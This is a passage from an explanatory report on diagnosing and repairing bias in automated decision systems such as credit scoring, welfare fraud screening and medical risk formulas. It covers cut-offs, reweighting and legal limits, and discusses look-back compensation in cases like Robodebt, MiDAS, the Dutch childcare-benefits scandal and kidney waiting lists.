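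Workday also argues that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is a fair reason not to treat a rejection as proof that the software caused it, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect. Applicants can have similar experiences with both groups of employers even if one group rejects older applicants at a higher rate. Comparing rejection rates by age between the two groups would be a much better test, but neither side has produced the data for it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

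### Finding the likely cause

An audit can find a disparity without showing what caused it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and every refused applicant has a score of either 0.20 or 0.45. The model is well calibrated, so in both groups 20 per cent of people with the lower score would repay and 45 per cent of those with the higher one would. If a fifth of the refused applicants in A and seven-tenths of those in B have the higher score, then 25 per cent of refusals in A are wrongful and 37.5 per cent in B, as the audit found. The disparity arises because a larger share of the refused applicants in B scored just below the cut-off, not because the model underestimates people in B relative to people in A with the same score.

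The auditor should therefore compare people with the same score. If people who score 0.45 would repay 45 per cent of the time in A but 60 per cent in B, the model underestimates repayment in B, and the auditor should next examine its data and what it was trained to predict. If the rates match, the cut-off or a lack of information about people near it is a more likely explanation for the gap. Several causes can be present at once, so the auditor should rerun the sample after correcting each one and see how much of the gap remains.

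| Likely cause | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Scores change when reviewers correct the files, and the same kind of error recurs | Rerun the same version on corrected data; trace the entries to their source |
| Wrong target | The model predicts what it learned to predict, but that isn't what the lender cares about, such as any late payment instead of default | Compare scores with both outcomes, for each group |
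| Badly placed cut-off | Scores are accurate, but many people just below the cut-off are good enough risks by the lender's own standard | Compare repayment just above and just below the cut-off, using trial loans or records from other lenders |
| Changed population | The model was accurate at launch and became less so as the applicants or the economy changed | Plot errors by month; compare recent applicants with those in the training data |
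| Use outside the intended purpose | Errors cluster in a product, region or type of customer that the developer's documents exclude or never mention | Compare actual use with the documents; test the intended and unintended uses separately |

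## What a developer can change after a finding

The lender in the example now knows that it wrongly refuses 15 in 100 applicants from group B and 5 in 100 from group A, and it has some idea why. It could switch the system off immediately or spend a year building a better one. Most developers will need a quick measure to limit the harm first, and a lasting one to remove its cause later.

The table lists the options from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for a lender with its own technical staff. A lender that bought its model can take several of these steps alone, but it needs the developer for any that involve retraining.

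| Option | Fault it suits | Time and access | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the system or restore an earlier version | Any severe harm; a fault that arrived with an update | Hours; restoring needs a stored copy of the old version | Run recent applications through both versions |
| Send some cases to people | Errors in cases the lender can pick out | Days; trained staff | Re-examine a random sample of the officers' decisions |
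| Move the cut-off | Accurate scores but too strict a rule | Days; control of the setting | Follow repayment among the newly approved |
| Adjust the scores | Scores that are consistently too high or too low | Weeks; scores and repayment records | Compare predicted with actual repayment on new loans |
| Correct data or drop a feature | Wrong entries; a misleading feature | Weeks or months; the source of the data, or the model's training data | Rerun old applications and compare errors by group |
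| Change what the model predicts | A wrong target | Months; records of the new target | Compare scores with the outcome the lender cares about |
| Retrain with different weights or a fairness constraint | A disparity that remains when data and target are right | Months; training data and group membership | Test on applications that played no part in the training |
| Narrow the permitted use | Errors in one product or type of customer | Days to announce, months to arrange an alternative | Search the logs for use outside the limits |
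| Withdraw the system | A fault that no repair removes | Months, to build a replacement | Measure the replacement's errors too |

### Limiting the harm within days

When a lender suspends its system, its officers have to decide applications themselves. At an hour each, 10,000 applications would take 10,000 hours. The lender could keep the automated approvals and hold only the 2,400 refusals for officers to review, but if it has too few officers even for those, applicants will wait weeks and often still be refused.

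Restoring an earlier version avoids the queue but brings back that version's faults. In the example of an audit across two versions, the lender that replaced its model in March would have widened its gap from 5 percentage points back to 20 by restoring the old one. The developer should also keep a copy of the faulty version to rerun old cases.

If the errors cluster in cases the lender can identify, it can have officers decide those cases and keep automating the rest. Suppose 550 of the refused applicants scored just below the cut-off, 300 in A and 250 in B, and 150 in each group would have repaid. Reviewing these 550 files would cover 300 of the 700 wrongful refusals with less than a quarter of the paperwork. If the officers, like the reviewers in the audit example, recognise 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals and mistakenly approve 10 per cent of the others, they will approve 240 people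 who repay and 25 who default. They would probably do worse in practice, because cases near the cut-off are the hardest to judge.

### What a lower cut-off achieves

The lender could instead lower the cut-off far enough to approve all 550. Wrongful refusals would then fall from 400 to 250 in A (3.1 per 100 applicants) and from 300 to 150 in B (7.5 per 100). The change would also add 250 defaults, 150 in A and 100 in B.

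| | Wrongful refusals per 100 in A | Wrongful refusals per 100 in B | B compared with A | New defaults | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 15.0 | 3.0 times | 0 | 0 |
| Appeals | 4.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 times | 0 | 55 |
| Officers review the 550 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 2.6 times | 25 | 550 |
| Lower cut-off | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.4 times | 250 | 0 |

The lower cut-off prevents 300 wrongful refusals, compared with 44 through appeals, and it narrows the disparity without anyone having to appeal. But appeals cause no defaults, because everyone who appeals in the example would have repaid. A default also hurts the borrower, leaving her with a debt she can't pay and a damaged credit record.

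Whether the exchange is worth it depends on whose losses count. With the earlier figures, in which a bad loan costs the lender four times what a good one earns, the lender gains 300 and loses 1,000. A lender that counts only its own profits and losses will therefore keep the current cut-off. If it also counts the harm of a wrongful refusal at three times its profit on a good loan, sparing 300 people adds 900, and the change produces a net gain of 200. All of that gain comes from B, where 60 per cent of the newly approved repay. In A only half do, so the gains and losses cancel out.

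Changing the cut-off is easier to check than most options because the lender can see whether the newly approved people repay. It could first approve a random fifth of the 550 and wait for the results, expecting about 50 defaults. If far fewer than half repaid, it could restore the old cut-off.

### Why separate cut-offs for each group may be unlawful

Since the benefit is in B, the lender might consider lowering the cut-off only there. Wrongful refusals in B would still fall to 7.5 per 100, 50% more than A's 5, and the lender would have 100 additional defaults instead of 250. It can probably do this if A and B are new and existing customers, but if they are ethnic groups, two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their ethnicity.

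American lawyers call it disparate treatment when a developer sets different cut-offs for different protected groups. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes this from disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group disproportionately. A single cut-off for everybody can produce disparate impact but not disparate treatment. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) discusses separate loan cut-offs as a way to equalise opportunity, and finds a significant likelihood that they would violate the constitutional principle against classifying people by race.

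A lender can't avoid the problem by guessing people's group from their names or postcodes. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that treatment based on an inferred race or sex can still be disparate treatment, and that altering cut-off scores on that basis violates Title VII, the US federal law on discrimination at work. The paper covers employment, education and housing, so its analysis applies to loans only by analogy. EU law also forbids treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin when they seek goods and services. It allows some positive action, but a bank that relied on that exception would be taking a risk.

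The law on disparate impact has become less settled. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), recent regulatory developments have changed how American law treats algorithmic discrimination, and consumer-protection rules against unfair practices could also be used to address it.

Using group data to design the system is safer for a developer than using them in individual decisions. The developer can train several equally accurate models, compare their wrongful refusals by group, and pick the model with the smallest gap between groups. The same model and cut-off then apply to every applicant. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concerns whether the law requires companies to look for such models.

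### Adjusting scores, data and features

A developer can leave the model as it is and convert its scores afterwards, which statisticians call recalibration. If people with a score of 0.45 repay 55 per cent of the time, the software replaces 0.45 with 0.55. This requires only the scores and the repayment records, although the lender has few records for people below the cut-off. If the conversion keeps everyone in the same order, it affects who gets a loan only in the way that moving the cut-off would. It can also change interest rates if the lender uses the score to set them.

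A single conversion for everybody also averages over the groups. Suppose 300 people in A and 100 in B have a score of 0.45, and 45 per cent of those in A and 60 per cent of those in B would repay. That is 195 of 400 people, so the conversion turns 0.45 into about 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.50, the lender still refuses all of them, including the people in B, whose repayment rate the model underestimates. Separate conversions would solve this but raise the same legal problem as separate cut-offs. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large American online lender, reports that the lender could correct the miscalibration by including race and gender in its risk models, but would break fair lending law by doing so.

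An overall average is a poor check on a recalibrated model, because scores that are too high for some people and too low for others can cancel out. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sorts people into sets according to how their features predict the outcome, then measures the average error in each set on held-out data. The method needs only the features, outcomes and predictions, so a lender could use it on a model it bought. In 15 of 17 simulations with an error planted for one demographic group, it located the error better than the strongest alternative. It missed more when the error was unrelated to the outcome. Sets with too few people are labelled untested instead of being passed.

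Wrong data should be corrected at the source. If a credit agency matches debts by name alone, it should also match by date of birth and address. But cleaning the incoming data while keeping the old model can create a new error. The model learned from files in which some of the debts belonged to strangers, so it treats a recorded debt as a weaker warning than it now is. It will overestimate the creditworthiness of applicants who really are in debt until the developer retrains it on corrected files.

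Dropping a feature means retraining the model, and the new model may reconstruct much of the lost information from the remaining features. Removal can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a medical risk model for a population in which underreporting of family history differed by race. With race as a feature, 74.4 per cent of the people in the top half of predicted risk were Black. Without it, the figure was 66.1 per cent, because the model underestimated Black participants' risk. The developer should therefore compare errors by group before and after removing a feature.

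### Changing what the model predicts

Better data and new cut-offs won't fix a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

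A patient at or above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for the programme, according to Chicago Booth's research summary *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. At that level, Black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of future care, and it did so about equally well for both groups, so an audit that compared the scores with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients typically generate lower costs than equally ill white patients because they are less likely to receive treatment.

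Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the automatic candidates and would have made up 46.5 per cent without the bias. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients after accounting for risk score. HealthExec reports that the researchers reduced this excess by 84 per cent by retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost. That would leave about 7,800 excess conditions.

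That large improvement came from changing the target, but it was measured on stored data and doesn't show that any hospital enrolled more Black patients. The new target is also imperfect, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who get less care get fewer diagnoses. Developers can compare candidate targets on a small sample before they commit to one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions on 1,024 records, 3 per cent of the data available.

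Within weeks of the finding, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, the company behind the product, to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, as Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports. Two senators wrote to major insurers. Yet Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use. Even when a developer has a working repair, some customers may not install it.

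A 2024 federal health rule puts duties on the hospitals and insurers that use such tools, whatever the developer's own obligations. The US health department declined to make developers share the liability, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. Hospitals and insurers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that a reorganisation and new priorities at the department had made enforcement less certain.

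### Retraining with weights or a constraint

A developer who retrains a model normally lets every past case count equally. Reweighting gives some cases more influence. The software looks for the model that minimises

Σ wᵢ · error(yᵢ, p̂(xᵢ))

where wᵢ is the weight of past case i. A case with a weight of 2 counts as if it had occurred twice. If the lender doubles the weight of borrowers in B who repaid, the new model will tend to score people with similar features higher.

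A fairness constraint directly limits the difference between groups. The developer asks for the most accurate model whose rates of wrongful refusal differ by no more than, say, 2 per 100 applicants. The software can meet that limit by wrongly refusing more applicants in group A. If wrongful refusals in A rose from 400 to 1,200, both groups would have a rate of 15 per 100. The developer must therefore check each group's rate as well as the difference. It must also estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, since every model would pass a test on approved borrowers alone.

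### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for closer investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. An investigation can mean requests for bank records and visits to the applicant's home, so the city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group.

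The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model and the results, found that applicants without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

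The city then changed the weights of past applications. Among those that had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western ones more. Among the rest, it did the opposite. The disparity by nationality almost disappeared, and the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
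|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 per cent |

The pilot may have been too small to establish the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher would mean it wrongly flagged about 18.3 per cent of the women. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 3.3-point difference runs from just below zero to about 7 points, so chance could explain it. The city also concluded, on openresearch.amsterdam, that its analysis of bias was inconclusive.

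The city and Lighthouse Reports disagree about the model's accuracy. The city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, with hardly any improvement in finding applications that deserved one. It adds that the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, though not necessarily the new disparity.

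Even the successful correction had side effects. Among the people the first model flagged, 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the others were flagged wrongly. Reweighting closed the gap the city had chosen to address but widened this one. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could become fairer to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly.

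The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called returning to the caseworkers a decision in its own right. He has a point, but the city had promised to prevent discrimination by the model, and the pilot gave it no evidence that it had succeeded.

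### Retraining on operators' overrides

A log of overrides is incomplete as training data because it leaves out the errors that officers missed or ignored. The officers in the example reversed 100 of the 400 wrongful refusals in A and 20 of the 300 in B. If the developer labels every refusal they left in place as correct, the training data will mislabel the remaining 300 in A (75 per cent) and 280 in B (93 per cent). The next model will then learn the officers' tendency to correct a smaller share of the errors in B, along with the corrections they did make.

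Officers can also override in the wrong direction. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. A model trained to match those judges would recommend more detention. If the new scores then influence later human decisions, and the developer trains on those too, the error can grow with each round. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) describes this danger in recommender systems.

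Training on what happened after the override is safer. The developer should use overrides to identify cases, label those cases by whether the borrower repaid, and treat refusals that nobody reversed as unknown. If biased officers demand stronger evidence from people in B before approving them, the B borrowers they approve will repay unusually often, and a model trained on those loans will rate B favourably. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) calls this bias reversal and shows that, under its assumptions, the more biased the decision-maker, the more the resulting rule favours the disadvantaged group. This result requires that the officers act out of prejudice, that they see facts the model lacks, and that outcomes exist only for the people they approved. A lender can't count on all of these conditions, and even if they hold, the new model may overrate other applicants in B who lack the stronger evidence.

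A developer could also train the system to counteract its user's bias. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of his own race, and a system that learns this from his past decisions and recommends lower scores for them. The final decisions might be fairer, but the scores would depend on race and no longer represent the chance of repayment. A colleague without the same prejudice who used the scores would treat those applicants too harshly. Training the manager or showing him his record is a better remedy.

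### Narrowing the use, withdrawing the system and deleting the model

If the audit finds that the errors mainly affect self-employed applicants, the developer can exclude these applicants from the model's permitted use. The developer should make the software send their applications to an officer, because a sentence in the manual is easy to overlook. These applicants may then wait longer, or get no loan at all if the lender decides that manual review costs too much. The lender should therefore compare their approval rate and waiting time before and after the change.

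Withdrawal makes sense when repairs keep failing, or when the people affected object to the system's purpose and not only to its errors. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, asked the city to stop in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot ended. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that reweighting could not have resolved.

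A regulator can go further and order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms that came even partly from the illegally collected data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app Everalbum ninety days to delete the models it had built with such data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC does this because a company that deletes the data but keeps the model retains what it gained from the data.

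These orders punish companies for how they obtained their data, so the lender in the example, which collected its data lawfully, would probably not face one for a disparity alone. The nearest precedent is the FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the chain from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the models as well as the images.

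The FTC has since become more cautious. An FTC official once called deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy (IAPP, *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called such orders "the more extreme measures", though he insisted that no option had been ruled out (Law360). In December 2025 the agency had also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews, because it considered the case an undue burden on AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). A company that harms people with a faulty model has less reason to fear deletion than it had in 2023, although the Rytr order did not concern illegally collected data and one commissioner's remarks are not a policy.

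Deletion also has drawbacks for the people harmed. A developer that keeps the same data and the same target can train a similar model within weeks, and once the old version is gone, nobody can rerun a refused application on it. A regulator should require the company to lodge a sealed copy with it first. (Developers of text and image generators sometimes try to remove the influence of particular data and keep the model.)

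### Does repairing the system reach everyone?

In the lending example, one change of setting prevented about seven times as many wrongful refusals as appeals corrected. It also helped people who would never have known that the lender had misjudged them. This is a strong argument for the developer-led route when a fault is common and measurable, but it assumes that the developer finds the fault and repairs it honestly.

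Developers usually judge their own repairs. They choose the measure, the test data and when to declare success, and they may keep unfavourable results private, as Workday may with its bias tests. The care-management score affected tens of millions of people a year, yet Obermeyer said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors had all failed to notice the bias.

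Outsiders can check a repair without seeing inside the model. Obermeyer proposed to the Senate committee that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose predictions prove accurate on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such evaluations free of charge, so he has an interest in the proposal. Getting access to the data remains difficult. Amsterdam was unusually open, but privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

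Repairs also move errors to other people. The lower cut-off gives 250 borrowers a loan they can't repay, and Smart Check's reweighting left parents worse off. Keeping the old system is no more neutral than changing it, since the old system distributed errors too. But that justifies a repair only if the developer has measured who will be worse off. The people who will bear the new errors should also have a say beforehand, since they can't be expected to accept a trade-off that the developer made without consulting them.

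These changes may not help someone whose case is unusual. An applicant with a signed contract for a better-paid job still has no field to enter it in, however well the developer reweights past loans. If such contracts keep coming up in appeals, the developer can add a field, and the next applicant won't need to appeal. But a form can't have a field for everything, and a fact that matters to one applicant in 10,000 is too rare for a model to learn from. That applicant still needs an officer who will read the evidence and has the authority to approve the loan.

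## Reopening past decisions and repairing the harm

When the lender in the example lowers its cut-off, future applicants benefit, but the people it has already wrongly refused still have no loan. To help them, the lender has to carry out a look-back review, in which it searches its past decisions for those the fault affected, decides them again and makes up for what people lost. Unlike an appeal, a look-back can reach people who never suspected a mistake.

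Four large public reviews of past decisions show that the process can take a long time and miss some of the people affected. Three concern welfare payments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and the fourth concerns the American waiting list for kidney transplants.

### What the software did and what people did

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used the Robodebt system to recover overpaid benefits. The software took a recipient's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have had an income while claiming benefits, and to owe money. The fault lay in the policy of treating an average as proof of a debt. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt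 scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that, according to a royal commission (a public inquiry), officials went ahead with it although they knew it was unlawful.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million automated system, MiDAS, that accused claimants of fraud and imposed large fines. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the results (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024)). After imposing the fines, the state seized people's wages and tax refunds.

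In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, a risk model helped select which parents' claims officials would check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had used nationality in that selection in a discriminatory way. But most of the damage came afterwards, from officials and policy. Officials stopped benefits without assessing the individual case, asked for far too many documents, or rejected claims over the slightest irregularity. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from State Secretary Sandra Palmen, lists these practices among the criteria for recognising a parent as a victim.

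The kidney case involved only a formula. American doctors use a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below. Until 2021, laboratory reports typically gave two estimates, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *Rewriting race-based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access*. One common formula multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. This raised a 19 to a 22, so a Black patient had to become sicker than others before her waiting time began.

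### Choosing the period and finding the people

The lender must first choose which decisions to reopen. The review period should begin when the faulty version or rule came into use, and cover every later version with the same fault. If it begins with the first complaint, the review leaves out the people harmed earliest.

A legal deadline can also exclude people who were harmed. Michigan's agency reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Legal News reports that when some of the accused sued for damages, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the state seized a month earlier could not share in the eventual settlement, despite having suffered the same wrong.

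The next step is to identify the people affected, preferably from the organisation's own files. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, required every kidney programme to find the Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and apply for a correction on their behalf, so patients did not have to ask (UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). To help, it gave programmes a data file listing their current Black candidates.

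The Dutch government instead invited parents to come forward by the end of 2023. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) counts 69,577 applicants, of whom the authorities had recognised 43,753 as victims by the end of 2025. Officials therefore also had to process about 26,000 applications from people they did not recognise as victims. The figures exclude victims who never applied.

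### Deciding again

A look-back needs a rule for the correct decision that is clear enough for two reviewers to reach the same answer. The kidney programmes had one. According to SRTR, the American transplant registry, a candidate qualified if her records showed an estimate above 20 with race in the formula and 20 or below without it. Her waiting time then started from the date of that estimate. Robodebt also allowed a simple rule, because a debt based only on averaged income had no legal basis and the government could cancel it.

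The Dutch criteria concern how officials behaved towards each family, so case workers had to reconstruct several years of events and hear the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed a quick initial check and were recognised only after the fuller assessment. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the check, and nobody knows how many of them would have succeeded in the fuller assessment.

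In the lending example, the lender reruns the 2,400 refused applications with the new cut-off, and 550 people pass. The lender should use their details from the time of the refusal to decide whether it owes them anything, and their current details to decide whether to lend now. An applicant who has since lost her job may deserve compensation for the earlier refusal even if a new loan would harm her.

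### Automatic correction or claims

The lender can now pay people automatically or invite them to claim. Suppose it pays €500 to each person it compensates, and an officer needs an hour to check each file, at a cost of €100. Suppose also that the officers are as accurate as in the earlier example, and that people claim at the same rates as they appealed.

| Option | People paid | Wrongly refused people paid, out of 700 | People paid who would have defaulted | Cost |
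|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone it refused | 2,400 | 700 | 1,700 | €1,200,000 |
| Pay the 550 who pass the new cut-off | 550 | 300 | 250 | €275,000 |
| Have officers check the 550 first | 265 | 240 | 25 | €187,500 |
| Invite claims and check them | 44 | 44 | 0 | €27,500 |

Claims cost the lender the least mainly because 656 wrongly refused people get nothing. Checking the 550 files costs €55,000 and avoids 285 payments, so it is cheaper than paying everyone in the group only if each payment exceeds about €193.

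In practice, claims processes lose many people. About 125,000 people registered for Robodebt's latest compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is 28 per cent of the 440,000 affected by the scheme, although some of the others may not have been eligible. In Michigan, people had to submit a registration form and a separate claim form nine days apart (Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023)). About 3,000 people shared the money, or 6 per cent of those MiDAS had accused, though the court's cut-off date explains much of the shortfall.

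An employer can repay even small sums without waiting for staff to claim them. According to Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka*, National Australia Bank underpaid 65,999 current and former staff between 2012 and 2026, and its individual repayments start at 5 dollars. If the bank cannot find someone, it will transfer their money to a government account, where they can look for it later. Automatic correction can still be slow, as the bank reported the problem itself in late 2019 and is only now finishing.

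### Telling people and restoring what they lost

A useful notice states what went wrong, what the organisation has already changed and what the recipient still has to do. Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments, sent the Robodebt notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, depending on how it usually contacted each person. People who received a false debt notice from an agency may distrust its next message, so it also helps if a lawyer or an independent body can confirm that the offer is genuine.

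Restoration means putting people back where the correct decision would have left them, for example by refunding money or cancelling a debt. A lender can offer the loan on the original terms and ask credit agencies to delete any record of the refusal. From January 2023 to June 2025, the kidney programmes restored waiting time for 21,119 candidates, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The study it reports linked the policy to about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study compared trends instead of assigning patients at random, so other changes may have contributed.

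Kidneys are scarce, and when one candidate moves up the list, others move down. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, a second-hand summary of the same study, says that transplant rates for other candidates did not change significantly. That is reassuring, but some individuals may still have waited longer. The OPTN could still justify the change, because those ahead had gained their places partly through a formula that held other people back.

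Compensation covers the consequences that restoration does not fix, such as the interest on an expensive loan or a home lost because of a false debt. All three welfare schemes slowed down at this stage.

### Where the compensation schemes stand

Australia agreed in 2020 to return more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The compensation, which also had to cover legal costs, came to A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, or about A$3,800 for each person who registered.

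Claimants in the new robodebt settlement can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026). People who missed the final registration date in May 2026 get nothing from the new settlement.

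Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings in 2017, reversed 85 per cent of them and began to refund $20.8 million (Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017)). The lawsuit over damages took until January 2024, when a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, or roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), class members would receive more than the state had falsely claimed from them. The court expected them to be paid before April that year.

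Dutch parents recognised as victims get back what the tax office wrongly took, plus a quarter of that sum for material damage and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. The minimum total is €30,000. If the tax office wrongly took €10,000 from a parent and the problems lasted six years, the three amounts would be €10,000, €2,500 and €6,000. These add up to €18,500, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum. About 60 per cent of victims received exactly €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

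The authorities had completed nearly all of these assessments by the end of 2025, but about 7,400 parents were still contesting the result in February 2026 (Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026)). Of the objections formally decided, 37 per cent succeeded at least in part.

Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim additional damages. By March 2026 about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received compensation, and another 9,000 were waiting for a commission that would have needed 15 years to reach them all (Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026)). The government has since steered those waiting towards two faster routes that use standard amounts.

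It wants to finish by the end of 2027, but in September Palmen warned that it might miss that deadline. The foundation SGH, which runs one of the two routes, settles about 300 claims a month and needs to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years. The other route, an online portal, is about three times as fast, but four in five parents choose SGH, where they can tell someone their story.

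| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Kidney waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 440,000 | 49,910 accused | 43,753 recognised; full number unknown | 21,119 credited; full number unknown |
| Earlier correction | Refunds and cancelled debts, agreed in 2020 | 85% of findings reversed by 2017 | At least €30,000 each, mostly by the end of 2025 | Earlier start to waiting time, from January 2023 |
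| Further compensation | A$475 million | $20 million | More than 20,000 claims for additional damages | None |
| Share reached | About 28% registered for the new money | About 6% of the accused shared the settlement | 99% of recognised victims got the minimum | 40% of those eligible at one centre |
| State in late 2026 | Fixed payments due by March 2027; individual ones from mid-2028 | Approved in 2024 | Aims to finish by the end of 2027 | Continuing |

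### Why some repairs were quicker

The governments of Australia and Michigan reversed the decisions years before they compensated people for the consequences. Michigan took two years to reverse the fraud findings and more than eight to settle the damages. A government can reverse a fraud finding or cancel a debt by changing its own records, but compensating someone for a lost home depends on facts that it doesn't have and may dispute.

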